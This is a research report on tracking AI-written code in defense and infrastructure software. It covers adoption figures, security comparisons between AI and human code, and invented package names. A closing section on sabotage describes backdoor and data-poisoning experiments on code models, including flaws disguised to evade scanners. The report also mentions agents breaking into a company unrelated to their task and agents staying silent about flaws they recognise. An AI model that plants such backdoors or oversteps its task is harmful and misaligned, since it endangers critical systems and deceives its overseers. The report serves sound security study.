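# Tracking the provenance of AI-written code in defense and critical infrastructure software

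## How AI-written code enters defense and infrastructure software

AI-written code is code that an AI model generated or substantially changed, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. The simplest AI coding tools finish a line that a programmer has begun. The most capable, called coding agents, plan and carry out a change over many steps with little human input. Commercial developers now use these tools routinely, and the firms that supply armed forces and utilities use the same tools and the same free components. This is how AI-written code has reached military networks, power grids and industrial plants, mostly without anyone deciding that it should.

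Suppliers and operators seldom have a reliable record of which code AI wrote. That record is part of the software's provenance, its history of who or what wrote it, from what material, and how it became a running program.

### From source code to operation

*Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) traces the purchase of a command-and-control system, the software a headquarters uses to follow its units and send them orders. The purchase is a plausible scenario, not a documented case, but the layers in it are ordinary. Sandelin works on AI for command and control at a NATO agency but writes in a personal capacity.

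The contractor's developers write source code, which is text that people can read and edit, and keep it in a repository, which stores the current files and their earlier versions. When developers finish a piece of work, they record it as a commit, which is a change to the code base with a named author and a message. They often group commits into a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

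A coding agent fits easily into this routine. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe it as a language model running in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes an edit or a command, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. Some agents then write the commit message and make the commit. The commit may list the agent as author or as the developer's co-author, but users can turn this attribution off in a configuration file. So even within the contractor's team, which knows most about the code's origin, the written record of that origin can depend on a setting.

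The contractor writes only part of what it delivers. The rest consists of dependencies, outside code that a program needs in order to build or run, and those have dependencies of their own. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the example of a surveillance or targeting drone. Images from its camera may first pass through OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that rely on hundreds of further packages from contributors around the world. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) found 4,664 declared dependencies in 48 open-source projects that companies use to run AI systems. Following every link brought the count to 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. A command system may need far less code, but its developers also choose a limited number of components and receive many more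 that they never looked at.

Small teams of volunteers maintain many of these packages, using the same coding tools as companies. Sandelin notes that by February 2026, Anthropic was offering its coding agent, Claude Code, free to up to 10,000 open-source maintainers.

The application in Sandelin's scenario runs on the Linux operating system, whose maintainers have debated AI-generated patches since at least 2024. Linux relies on drivers and firmware, the low-level software that makes a particular piece of hardware work. Some of this software comes from manufacturers whose development practices are closed to outsiders. This layer matters even more for a substation controller, the computer that operates switches in one part of a power grid. Such a controller is operational technology, meaning a computer that controls physical equipment. A utility typically buys it as a finished device with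 the vendor's firmware already installed, so the utility has no commits to read.

The build turns source code into software that can run. Build scripts fetch the dependencies, translate the code into machine instructions and package the result, usually in an automated pipeline that also runs the tests. A coding agent can write both the scripts and the tests, which are easy to overlook because much of this code never ships with the product. Yet a build script determines what goes into the finished file, and a test can decide whether a faulty change gets through. Robbes and colleagues point out that agents use test results as feedback while they work, and that users may also ask agents to write the tests. In that case one model produces both the code and the check on it. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the standard example of how far a change at this stage can spread. Attackers compromised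 a trusted update mechanism and gained access to numerous government and company systems at once. The attack did not depend on AI-written code, but an update pipeline would distribute flaws in such code the same way.

Software keeps receiving patches after delivery for as long as it is in use, and each patch passes through the same stages. A program that its owner accepted before coding tools existed can therefore take in AI-written code later without any new purchase. There is some direct evidence of old code bases changing in this way. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They found that the .NET runtime, a foundation for many Windows and server programs, had added a configuration file for the widely used coding tool GitHub Copilot about 24 years after the project began. Such a file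 shows that someone set up the tool, but not how much code it wrote. The researchers also found that 55 percent of Claude Code's commits had bug-fixing words in their messages, compared with 42 percent of human commits in the same projects. Many patches consist of such repairs. Agents that work through pull requests lean towards new features instead.

The people, tools, components and build systems that a finished program depends on make up its software supply chain. Many agents sign their commits in open-source projects, so Sandelin's claim that nobody at any point in the chain records which code a human wrote and which a model generated is too strong there. The claim is closer to the truth for operators, because the signatures are in the repository's history, which customers generally do not receive with the finished program.

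### Three meanings of provenance

The provenance of AI-written code can refer to its authorship (which person or model wrote it), the model's training data (which examples shaped the model that wrote it), or the build (which source files, tools and machine produced the finished file).

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A signed build record can show that a file came from a particular commit without showing whether a person or a model wrote that commit. Even a perfect record of authorship doesn't stop someone from tampering with the build.

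Training data is probably the hardest of the three to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast ordinary software files, which engineers can compare and audit, with trained models, whose behavior is stored in learned numbers that are hard to interpret. Repeating a training run does not produce an identical model, so nobody can confirm a model's stated history by rebuilding it and comparing the files. A model may also descend from several earlier models and datasets belonging to different organizations, and existing formats for signed software records cannot represent that ancestry.

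Authorship is the main subject here. Build records matter because they could carry a statement of authorship to the operator, and training data matters because someone could tamper with it to change what a model writes. Writers on defense purchasing also use "provenance" in a political sense, to mean who controls a project. Just Security gives the example of easyjson, a programming library linked to engineers at VK, a Russian technology company. The library drew scrutiny in 2025 although nobody had identified malicious code in it. A record of which lines a model wrote would not settle questions about people's loyalties.

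### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured the share of all new code that AI writes, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also notes. The existing counts measure related quantities.

GitHub, the biggest host of code repositories, says in its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), that more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories as well as public ones. The 40 percent is a share of pull requests, not of code. A pull request can contain one changed line or ten thousand, and reviewers may reject it. The true share of agent-drafted pull requests is probably higher, because GitHub counted only agents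 that it could detect, as *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains. As a rough outside check, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) puts the agent-marked share of a sample of public pull requests at 32.5 percent in data up to late September.

In the roughly 315,000 projects where Khosravani and Mockus detected any AI-attributed commit, such commits rose from 1.6 percent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, well under half of GitHub's figure for pull requests that month. Part of the difference must come from counting different things in different sets of projects, but part comes from lost evidence. Projects often squash a pull request's commits into a single new one when they merge it, which can remove the agent's name. An independent dataset lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but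 Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 commits that carried its mark. They found 850,157 commits from Claude Code, but searching for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on, would have found only 3 percent of them. They treat their totals as a lower bound, and the true numbers may be much higher.

Two other counts bear more directly on the dependencies of defense and infrastructure programs. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents co-authored 10 percent of pull requests across a million repositories of critical open-source software in May 2026, up from 2 percent in October 2025. Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22 and 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Their threshold for adoption is low, since a single file indicating agent use is enough, but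 large and mature projects had adopted agents at rates comparable to small and immature ones. The old, established components that infrastructure operators rely on may therefore contain AI-written code.

Figures for code itself come from company statements and surveys. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall and 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers review that code before the company accepts it. In a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure is self-reported, and "significantly assisted" could include a lot of code that a person mostly wrote.

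Company statements about AI-written code are flawed evidence, and Microsoft's is an example. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's repositories, which leaves the share for Microsoft's products as a whole unknown. Outsiders cannot examine the company's private repositories. A function can also look the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, and Sandelin argues that access would not help much because no reliable method exists for measuring AI-written code after the fact.

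A company that runs its own coding tool can log what the tool produces when a developer accepts it, so Sandelin's suggestion that Microsoft cannot trace the code either doesn't quite follow. Robbes and colleagues cite such usage data from Meta, where an earlier tool generated 8 percent of the company's code. But the log stays inside the company and becomes less accurate as people edit and move the lines. A defense ministry that buys software from Microsoft has to take the company's percentage on trust, and even a correct percentage would not show which lines came from a model.

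There appears to be no published count of AI-written code in defense and infrastructure software. Sandelin argues that such code is already present at every level of the defense supply chain, but gives no count and says that no nation tracks that chain. The closest available evidence is a survey by RunSafe Security (2025), a company that sells protection for embedded systems (computers built into equipment). It asked more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on such systems in critical infrastructure. According to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*, 83.5 percent had deployed AI-generated code in working products, including industrial control systems and energy infrastructure.

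This is decent evidence that AI-written code is in use, but it doesn't show how much, since a respondent who shipped one generated function counts the same as one who shipped a whole controller. The answers are also a little odd, because only 80.5 percent said they use AI tools in their work, fewer than said they had deployed the output. Perhaps some received AI-written code from a supplier or read the questions loosely.

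Banning AI coding assistants does not make it any easier to establish how much code AI has written. In a survey of embedded-software organizations by the security company Black Duck, a quarter prohibited the assistants, and three-quarters of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. Almost one in five of the surveyed organizations therefore had AI-written code despite a ban.

None of this shows that the code is dangerous. People also write flawed code, and some plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviors added on purpose. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in XZ Utils, a compression tool present in most versions of Linux. It came from a contributor who had spent years earning the project's trust. Tracking AI authorship takes money and effort, and it adds little to ordinary testing if AI-written code carries the same risks as human code, accidental or deliberate, or if human reviewers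 reliably catch the flaws before the code goes into service. Tracking becomes valuable if some flaws are peculiar to models and reviewers miss them. It is most valuable if a particular model turns out to be compromised, because an operator would then need to find everything that model had written.

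## Security flaws in AI-written and human-written code

Nobody has settled whether models or people write more vulnerable code. Studies that directly compare the two disagree, and their results vary with the programming language, the task and the unit researchers use to count flaws. There is somewhat better evidence that models and people make different mistakes. These findings concern accidental flaws, since deliberate sabotage is a separate threat with its own defenses.

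### Early experiments

Hammond Pearce and colleagues published the first large security test of a coding tool, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in 2021. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a well-known type of weakness is easy to introduce, and had GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, finish them. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. This well-known figure describes Copilot's performance on tasks the researchers chose because they were risky, and no people completed the same programs. Later tests gave quite different rates. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists a rate of about 27 percent for Copilot in one test and at least 62 percent for nine models writing in C in another.

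Other studies compared people who coded with and without an AI assistant. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related tasks, such as encrypting a text, and gave most of them an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an assistant made critical security mistakes at most 10 percent more often than those without one.

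Owura Asare and colleagues had Copilot write the code at 153 places in C and C++ projects where a person had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the human flaw in about a third of cases and wrote the corrected version in about a quarter.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Several of Perry's tasks depended on knowing which ready-made function is safe to use, and a model trained on old public code may well suggest an outdated one. Sandoval's task mostly tested memory handling in C, which students often get wrong on their own, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. Asare's team looked only at places where a person had already made a mistake, so the human score was zero by design. A tool that repeats a third of those mistakes looks good by comparison, but a second human programmer would probably have avoided many of them too. All these experiments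 used models from 2021 and 2022, so their rates are weak evidence about current tools.

### Tests of function and security together

A security score means little unless the code also works, since a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. *BaxBench* (2025) therefore measured both on 392 tasks, each of which was to build the server side of a small web application. The resulting programs were tested first for whether they worked and then by attacking them. The best of 11 models produced working programs for about 60 percent of the tasks, and on average the attacks succeeded against more than half of the working programs.

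*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence that code is vulnerable. A label marking the code as vulnerable is at the bottom, and a working attack is near the top because it demonstrates the vulnerability. A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than a successful one is of vulnerability, because the program may have another flaw that nobody tried to exploit.

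Building an application from scratch is also unusual, since most programmers change existing code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on that kind of change with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. Each feature had originally contained a vulnerability that a developer later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked the agent to implement it from a description of what it should do. They then ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the fix. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0 percent of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8 percent.

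Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives the scores as of September 2026:

| Model and coding agent | Working (% of tasks) | Working and secure (% of tasks) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
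| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7 | 32.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Claude Code | 60.3 | 19.6 | 32.4 |

Security has improved, but more than half of the best model's working solutions still contained the flaw. One task, taken from the Vyper compiler, shows why functional tests miss so much. The compiler must copy an array's contents before recording the array's new length. If it does this in the wrong order, a safety check stops protecting the memory next to the array, but all of the project's functional tests still pass.

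The exact scores depend on how Endor treats memorized answers. The historical fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor gives no credit for a fix that the agent remembered or looked up, and that another AI model rules on each suspected case. This rule lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4 percent to 32.4 percent, but Fable 5.1's by only 3.9 points. Without it, Opus 5 would lead on security. Endor also leaves out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) offers a cleaner way to avoid memorization, using software to generate new tasks and the attacks to test them.

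None of these scores shows that agents write less secure code than people. The original developers failed every SusVibes task, because the benchmark includes only tasks they failed. Unlike the agents, the people who later wrote the secure versions knew about the flaw.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare agents with human developers more fairly. They traced 105 flaws in C and C++ projects to the changes that introduced them, then gave agents the same requirement and version of the code that the developer had faced. The best agent produced correct and secure code for 23.8 percent of the tasks. This design shows whether agents repeat human mistakes, but it omits every task that a person completed securely, some of which agents might fail.

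The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured rate of vulnerable code. Nong and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.3 to 6.0 percent of agents' working patches were vulnerable, compared with 57 percent of Fable 5.1's working solutions in Endor's test. The models and tests differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that every SusVibes task contains a known trap. The higher figure would greatly overstate the flaws an operator should expect in an ordinary update, and the lower one might understate them if the update touches passwords or network input.

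Developers can't reliably get secure code just by asking for it. The agents in SusVibes had received a general reminder about security, as had those in Endor's tests. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, while the share that worked fell slightly. When the model had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share that were both working and secure reached 14.5 percent, but the share that worked fell by seven percentage points, evidently because some of the extra precautions broke the feature.

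### The influence of surrounding code

Agents read existing code to learn a project's conventions, and some of that code is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by keeping the task the same and changing only the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents built 96 web applications in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, the share of correct and secure results fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications had relevant flaws, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

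The second experiment was closer to ordinary maintenance. The researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. Across 20 such pairs of tasks, the rate at which the five models wrote secure code was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91.0 percent to 42.0 percent.

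A one-sentence request for good security practice helped here, much more than the hints did in SusVibes. It brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent beside secure code, but only to 68.0 percent beside insecure code. An instruction to follow the project's existing style, a normal request, widened the gap. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, so ignorance does not fully explain the flaws. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

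If this holds outside the five projects in the experiment, it is risky to let an agent follow the existing conventions in old industrial software, because it could copy a flaw that a person wrote decades ago into a new patch. But people also copy from existing code, and the experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show that agents spread old flaws more readily than a new employee would.

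### Comparing models with people

A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same tasks, but hiring programmers to repeat thousands of tasks is expensive. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) instead collected 787,562 existing human-written functions (small named units of a program) from open-source projects. They gave three models each function's written description and opening line, and had them write the rest. The prompts did not ask for secure code. The researchers then scanned the human and AI versions with Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. The table gives the percentage of functions with at least one security finding.

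| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 5.72 |
| Java | 3.00 | 8.18 | 19.56 | 6.14 |
| C | 8.90 | 9.38 | 9.11 | 6.72 |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java, and DeepSeek-Coder did much worse in Java. In C the results were close, but people had more of the most serious findings: 13,565, compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Half of the human findings in C were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. All three models produced fewer buffer overflows but more race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two operations. Two of the models also produced roughly twice as many command injections, which let outside input run as a command. These differences are the best evidence that models and people make different mistakes. A team that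 looks mainly for buffer overflows because its human programmers tend to write them could miss the flaws that are more common in AI-written code.

For C, the result depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. Over the same set of functions, gpt-oss-20B had 17 percent fewer findings than people. But its functions averaged 14.5 lines and the human ones 26.4, so the model had about 12 findings per 1,000 lines and people had 8. The per-function rate seems fairer because both versions were supposed to do the same thing, though it isn't certain that they did. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases.

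There are other reasons for caution. The human functions came from published projects, where colleagues may have corrected them over the years, while the models had one attempt, without access to the rest of the project. The scanner also raises false alarms. And the models are old: the OpenAI model in the Python and Java rows is GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks that had caused the most trouble, and the scanner reported security problems in about a third of its answers. The weaknesses have evidently not disappeared, but this result cannot show how common they are because the tasks were especially troublesome.

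In practice, developers choose among a model's suggestions, edit them and test them. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied code that had been through this process. The researchers searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which part of the file each comment referred to. They compared about 37,000 of these pieces, and 7,471 whole files, with human code from the same project, in the same language and of similar length. They took the human code from before the project's first sign of AI use to make sure that people had written it.

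CodeQL, another scanner, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of the difference has little to do with security, since about half of the human alerts concerned unused or ineffective code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

The results by language are almost the reverse of those from the same-task comparison. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, and fewer in Python and Java. Human editing could explain some of the difference, as could the different scanners, models and units. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule about C, which much control software is written in.

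Mao and colleagues also had to rely on developers' comments to identify AI-written code. When they checked samples by hand, the AI label was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. The larger uncertainty is about developers who use AI without saying so in a comment. They may be less careful than those who credit ChatGPT, and the study could not identify their AI-written code. Software that infers authorship from the code itself could cover both groups, but it would also make errors.

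Several other field studies did not compare AI-written code with human-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Schreiber and Tippe on 7,703 GitHub files that named an AI tool as their source, 12.1 percent of which had at least one detectable weakness. That rate is hard to interpret without the size of the files. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and reports that 98.53 percent left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is weak evidence of safety, because most changes of any kind have nothing to do with security, and a pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no change. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 675 pull requests that all concerned security. Only 12 of those from the coding tool Cursor were still awaiting a decision, and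 five of them (41.7 percent) contained a detectable flaw.

Published vulnerabilities would be a better test than scanner alerts, because somebody has confirmed each one is real. Investigators would need to find the change that introduced the flaw and then establish who or what wrote that change. Most attempts fail at the first step. Chen and colleagues started their benchmark with 4,993 known vulnerabilities and could confirm the introducing change for only 254. The second step needs a record of authorship, which is usually missing.

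As a result, there is little scholarly work on the origins of published vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) instead searches for signs of coding agents in the commits cited in GitHub's security advisories. Most of those commits repair flaws, so they can show that agents help fix vulnerabilities, but not how many vulnerabilities agents caused.

### When output grows

Even if AI-written code has fewer flaws per line, a code base can end up with more flaws in total. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a year by hand, and a coding agent lets it write 200,000. At the rates that Mao and colleagues measured, the team's yearly alerts would change as follows:

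- By hand: 100 × 13.56 = 1,356 alerts
- With the agent: 200 × 10.04 = 2,008 alerts

The alert rate has fallen by 26 percent, but the total number of alerts has risen by 48 percent. At the lower rate, the total stays the same if output grows by 35 percent and rises if output grows more. High-risk alerts occurred at almost the same rate in both kinds of code, so their number would nearly double, from 52 to 103.

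The doubling is an assumption, and alerts are only a rough proxy for flaws. The extra lines may be useful enough to justify the extra risk. But a power grid operator has to patch the flaws regardless of how many lines they are spread over, and doubling the agent's speed does not double the speed of the people who check the code.

### One model's mistake in many projects

Total flaw counts also don't show how flaws relate to one another. A mistake that a programmer makes repeatedly affects the projects that programmer works on, but one that a popular model produces repeatedly could affect thousands of projects with no staff, suppliers or components in common. An attacker who understood the flaw in one of those projects would then find it easier to attack the rest.

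Shared libraries already create a similar danger, but a library has a name and a version number, so when someone finds a flaw, the maintainers can publish one fix and operators can search their systems for the affected version. Code that a model has written separately for each project has no such label, and the flaw may look a little different every time. A record of which model wrote which code would at least narrow the search for affected code.

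There is some evidence that different AI models produce the same types of security flaw. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical requests for automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. They found 17 types of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three products. However, they relied on another AI tool, Claude Code, to find the vulnerabilities. The types are also broad, so two scripts can both mishandle a password without being open to the same attack.

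Security findings in both DeepSeek-Coder's and people's Java code were concentrated in two types of weakness, leftover debugging code and sensitive information in log files. These made up 62.0 percent of the findings that Improta and colleagues recorded for the model and 49 percent of those for the human code. DeepSeek-Coder stands out more for quantity, with over eight times as many of these findings as people had for the same functions.

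Models also differ in which flaws they avoid. Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was relatively good at avoiding cryptographic mistakes and Gemini 3 Pro at controlling access, which suggests that a flaw specific to one model would not necessarily affect code from the others. These studies all count types of weakness, but none measures how often one model writes the same exploitable flaw into unrelated projects. That rate matters most here, and without it the size of this plausible danger is unknown.

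### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. People misspell package names, but they seldom make up a plausible package and write code that depends on it, so this is the clearest example of an error peculiar to models.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI-written code calls for packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages that the code called for. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open models did not exist. They found 205,474 different invented names. The models they tested are now several generations old, and current ones may well do better.

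The team took prompts that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. 43 percent of the invented names came back every time, so two developers who put the same question to the same model could receive the same nonexistent package. This shows that a model can repeat a mistake, though the mistake here is in a name and not in the logic of the code.

An invented name is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the developer notices. But if someone has since published malicious software under that name, the installation succeeds, and the malicious code runs on the developer's machine or becomes part of the product. The rate of invented names is therefore an upper limit on the opportunities for this kind of attack, and does not measure how many attacks have succeeded.

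AI coding assistants do not seem to verify the origin of the software they install. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install real research software in 1,920 trials, most of which included some evidence of origin, such as a digital signature or a list of components. The assistants opened such evidence in nine trials and never ran a command to verify it. They did no better when a signature came from the wrong party, or when using a version of the tool that paused for approval before each command. Every project in the experiment was genuine, so the results do not show how often an assistant would install an invented package.

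Shan concludes that verification has to be part of the program that runs the assistant. A build system that accepts packages only from an approved list gives similar protection, since an invented name will be on the list only if someone approves it by mistake.

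## Sabotage through a poisoned model or a hijacked coding tool

Unlike a model or person making a mistake, a saboteur chooses where to put a flaw and can pick one that tests and scanners are likely to miss. The flaw rates in ordinary code are therefore a poor guide to the risk of sabotage.

AI coding tools give saboteurs several new openings. An attacker could alter a model during training so that it writes vulnerable code. An attacker could also mislead an unaltered model with planted material or tamper with the program that runs it. An agent could also break its instructions to reach some goal, causing harm that no outsider planned. All publicly known models poisoned to write insecure code come from experiments, but a tampered coding tool has reached the public, and agents have broken into a company unrelated to their task.

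### Who could poison a model

Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from public websites and code repositories. During fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, which might teach it to complete Python code or refuse harmful requests. Data poisoning means planting material in either collection to change what the model does. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

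Almost anyone can try to poison a model's pretraining data by publishing text that a developer might collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one common training dataset. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, so an attacker might need to get hired by one. The most direct method is to change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. That requires an insider, or control of a server or plugin that holds the model.

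### Experiments with poisoned models

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tested both kinds of access on two code-completion models they trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One model copied the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had built into a code editor, and the other used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The attacks targeted a few security settings, such as the encryption method, and most used between 800 and 2,400 planted files.

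When the researchers altered the GPT-2 model's weights directly, an insecure encryption method went from never being the top suggestion to always being it. The attack could also target a particular project. In one test, the altered model put the insecure method first 73 percent of the time in the chosen project and almost never in others. In three case studies on real projects, the model's accuracy on ordinary code fell only from 92.6 percent to between 91.1 and 91.6 percent, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The existing defenses the researchers tried were largely ineffective.

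The ability to target a specific victim is probably the most worrying result for a defense supplier, because a backdoor that activates only for that victim is hard for anyone else to find. But these figures come from attacks on the model's weights, which require far more access than publishing a file, and the models were tiny by current standards.

The planted code in this kind of attack was also easy to recognize, so a developer who scanned the training files could have removed it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented a version with disguised flaws in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. They fine-tuned an existing model on 80,000 files, of which 160, or 0.2 percent, were poisoned, according to Sandelin. In the most selective versions of the attack, 95 to 185 of 400 suggestions were insecure when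 the cue was present, and at most two of 400 without it. Other versions produced up to 80 insecure suggestions out of 400 without the cue, which would give a defender a better chance of noticing the attack.

The researchers designed the disguises against three code scanners, and all three missed every one. CodeQL, which they had not used in the design, still caught up to 38 percent of the disguised examples, depending on the type of weakness. For the attack itself, they used only code that got past all five scanners in the study. GPT-4 found nothing wrong in 25 of 30 examples disguised against it, and Gemini Advanced caught five of the same 30. A defender therefore gains something by using a scanner or model that the attacker did not prepare for, although the gain in these tests was modest.

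Yan and colleagues also asked ten programmers to complete a task with the poisoned model, without telling them that the study was about security. Nine accepted at least one of two planted flaws as written. The tenth edited the code but left the flaw in. The programmers accepted code from a clean model about as readily, so the disguise may not have mattered much. They apparently weren't looking for security problems with either model.

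Later safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write secure code under normal conditions and exploitable code when the prompt contained a certain cue. The backdoor survived the usual methods of safety training, which reward good behavior or give the model good examples to imitate, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, the team trained models on inputs that provoked the bad behavior. This sometimes taught the models to recognize their cue more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

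Sandelin attributes the result for large models to their greater capacity to keep behaviors separate. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not establish it. Because the experiment started with a developer who wanted the backdoor, it is good evidence that a backdoor can last once it is there, but it does not show how easily an outsider could put one there.

Souly and colleagues studied poisoning by an outsider in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025. They tested whether an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, as earlier researchers had assumed. If so, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on more data and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable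 numbers), and generally used more training data for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (short pieces of text), so for the largest model the poisoned share was:

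- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = about 0.00016 percent of the training data

The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned two existing models. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

This removes a comforting assumption, but the backdoor made the models produce gibberish when they met the cue, not insecure code. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found backdoors affecting code harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish, and that nobody knows whether the study's finding holds for more complex behavior or larger models. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor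 that made a model switch languages slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

None of these experiments supports Sandelin's claim that a poisoning attack "needs 160 files to compromise a model that generates code for millions." Yan and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning of existing models, Hubinger's team built the backdoor in on purpose, and Souly and colleagues produced only gibberish. Nobody has publicly shown a complete attack, which would begin with a few public documents, persist through the whole training of a commercial model, and end with exploitable code in somebody's product. Each part looks feasible on its own, though, and it would be unwise to assume that the parts can't be combined.

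### Finding a backdoor in a model

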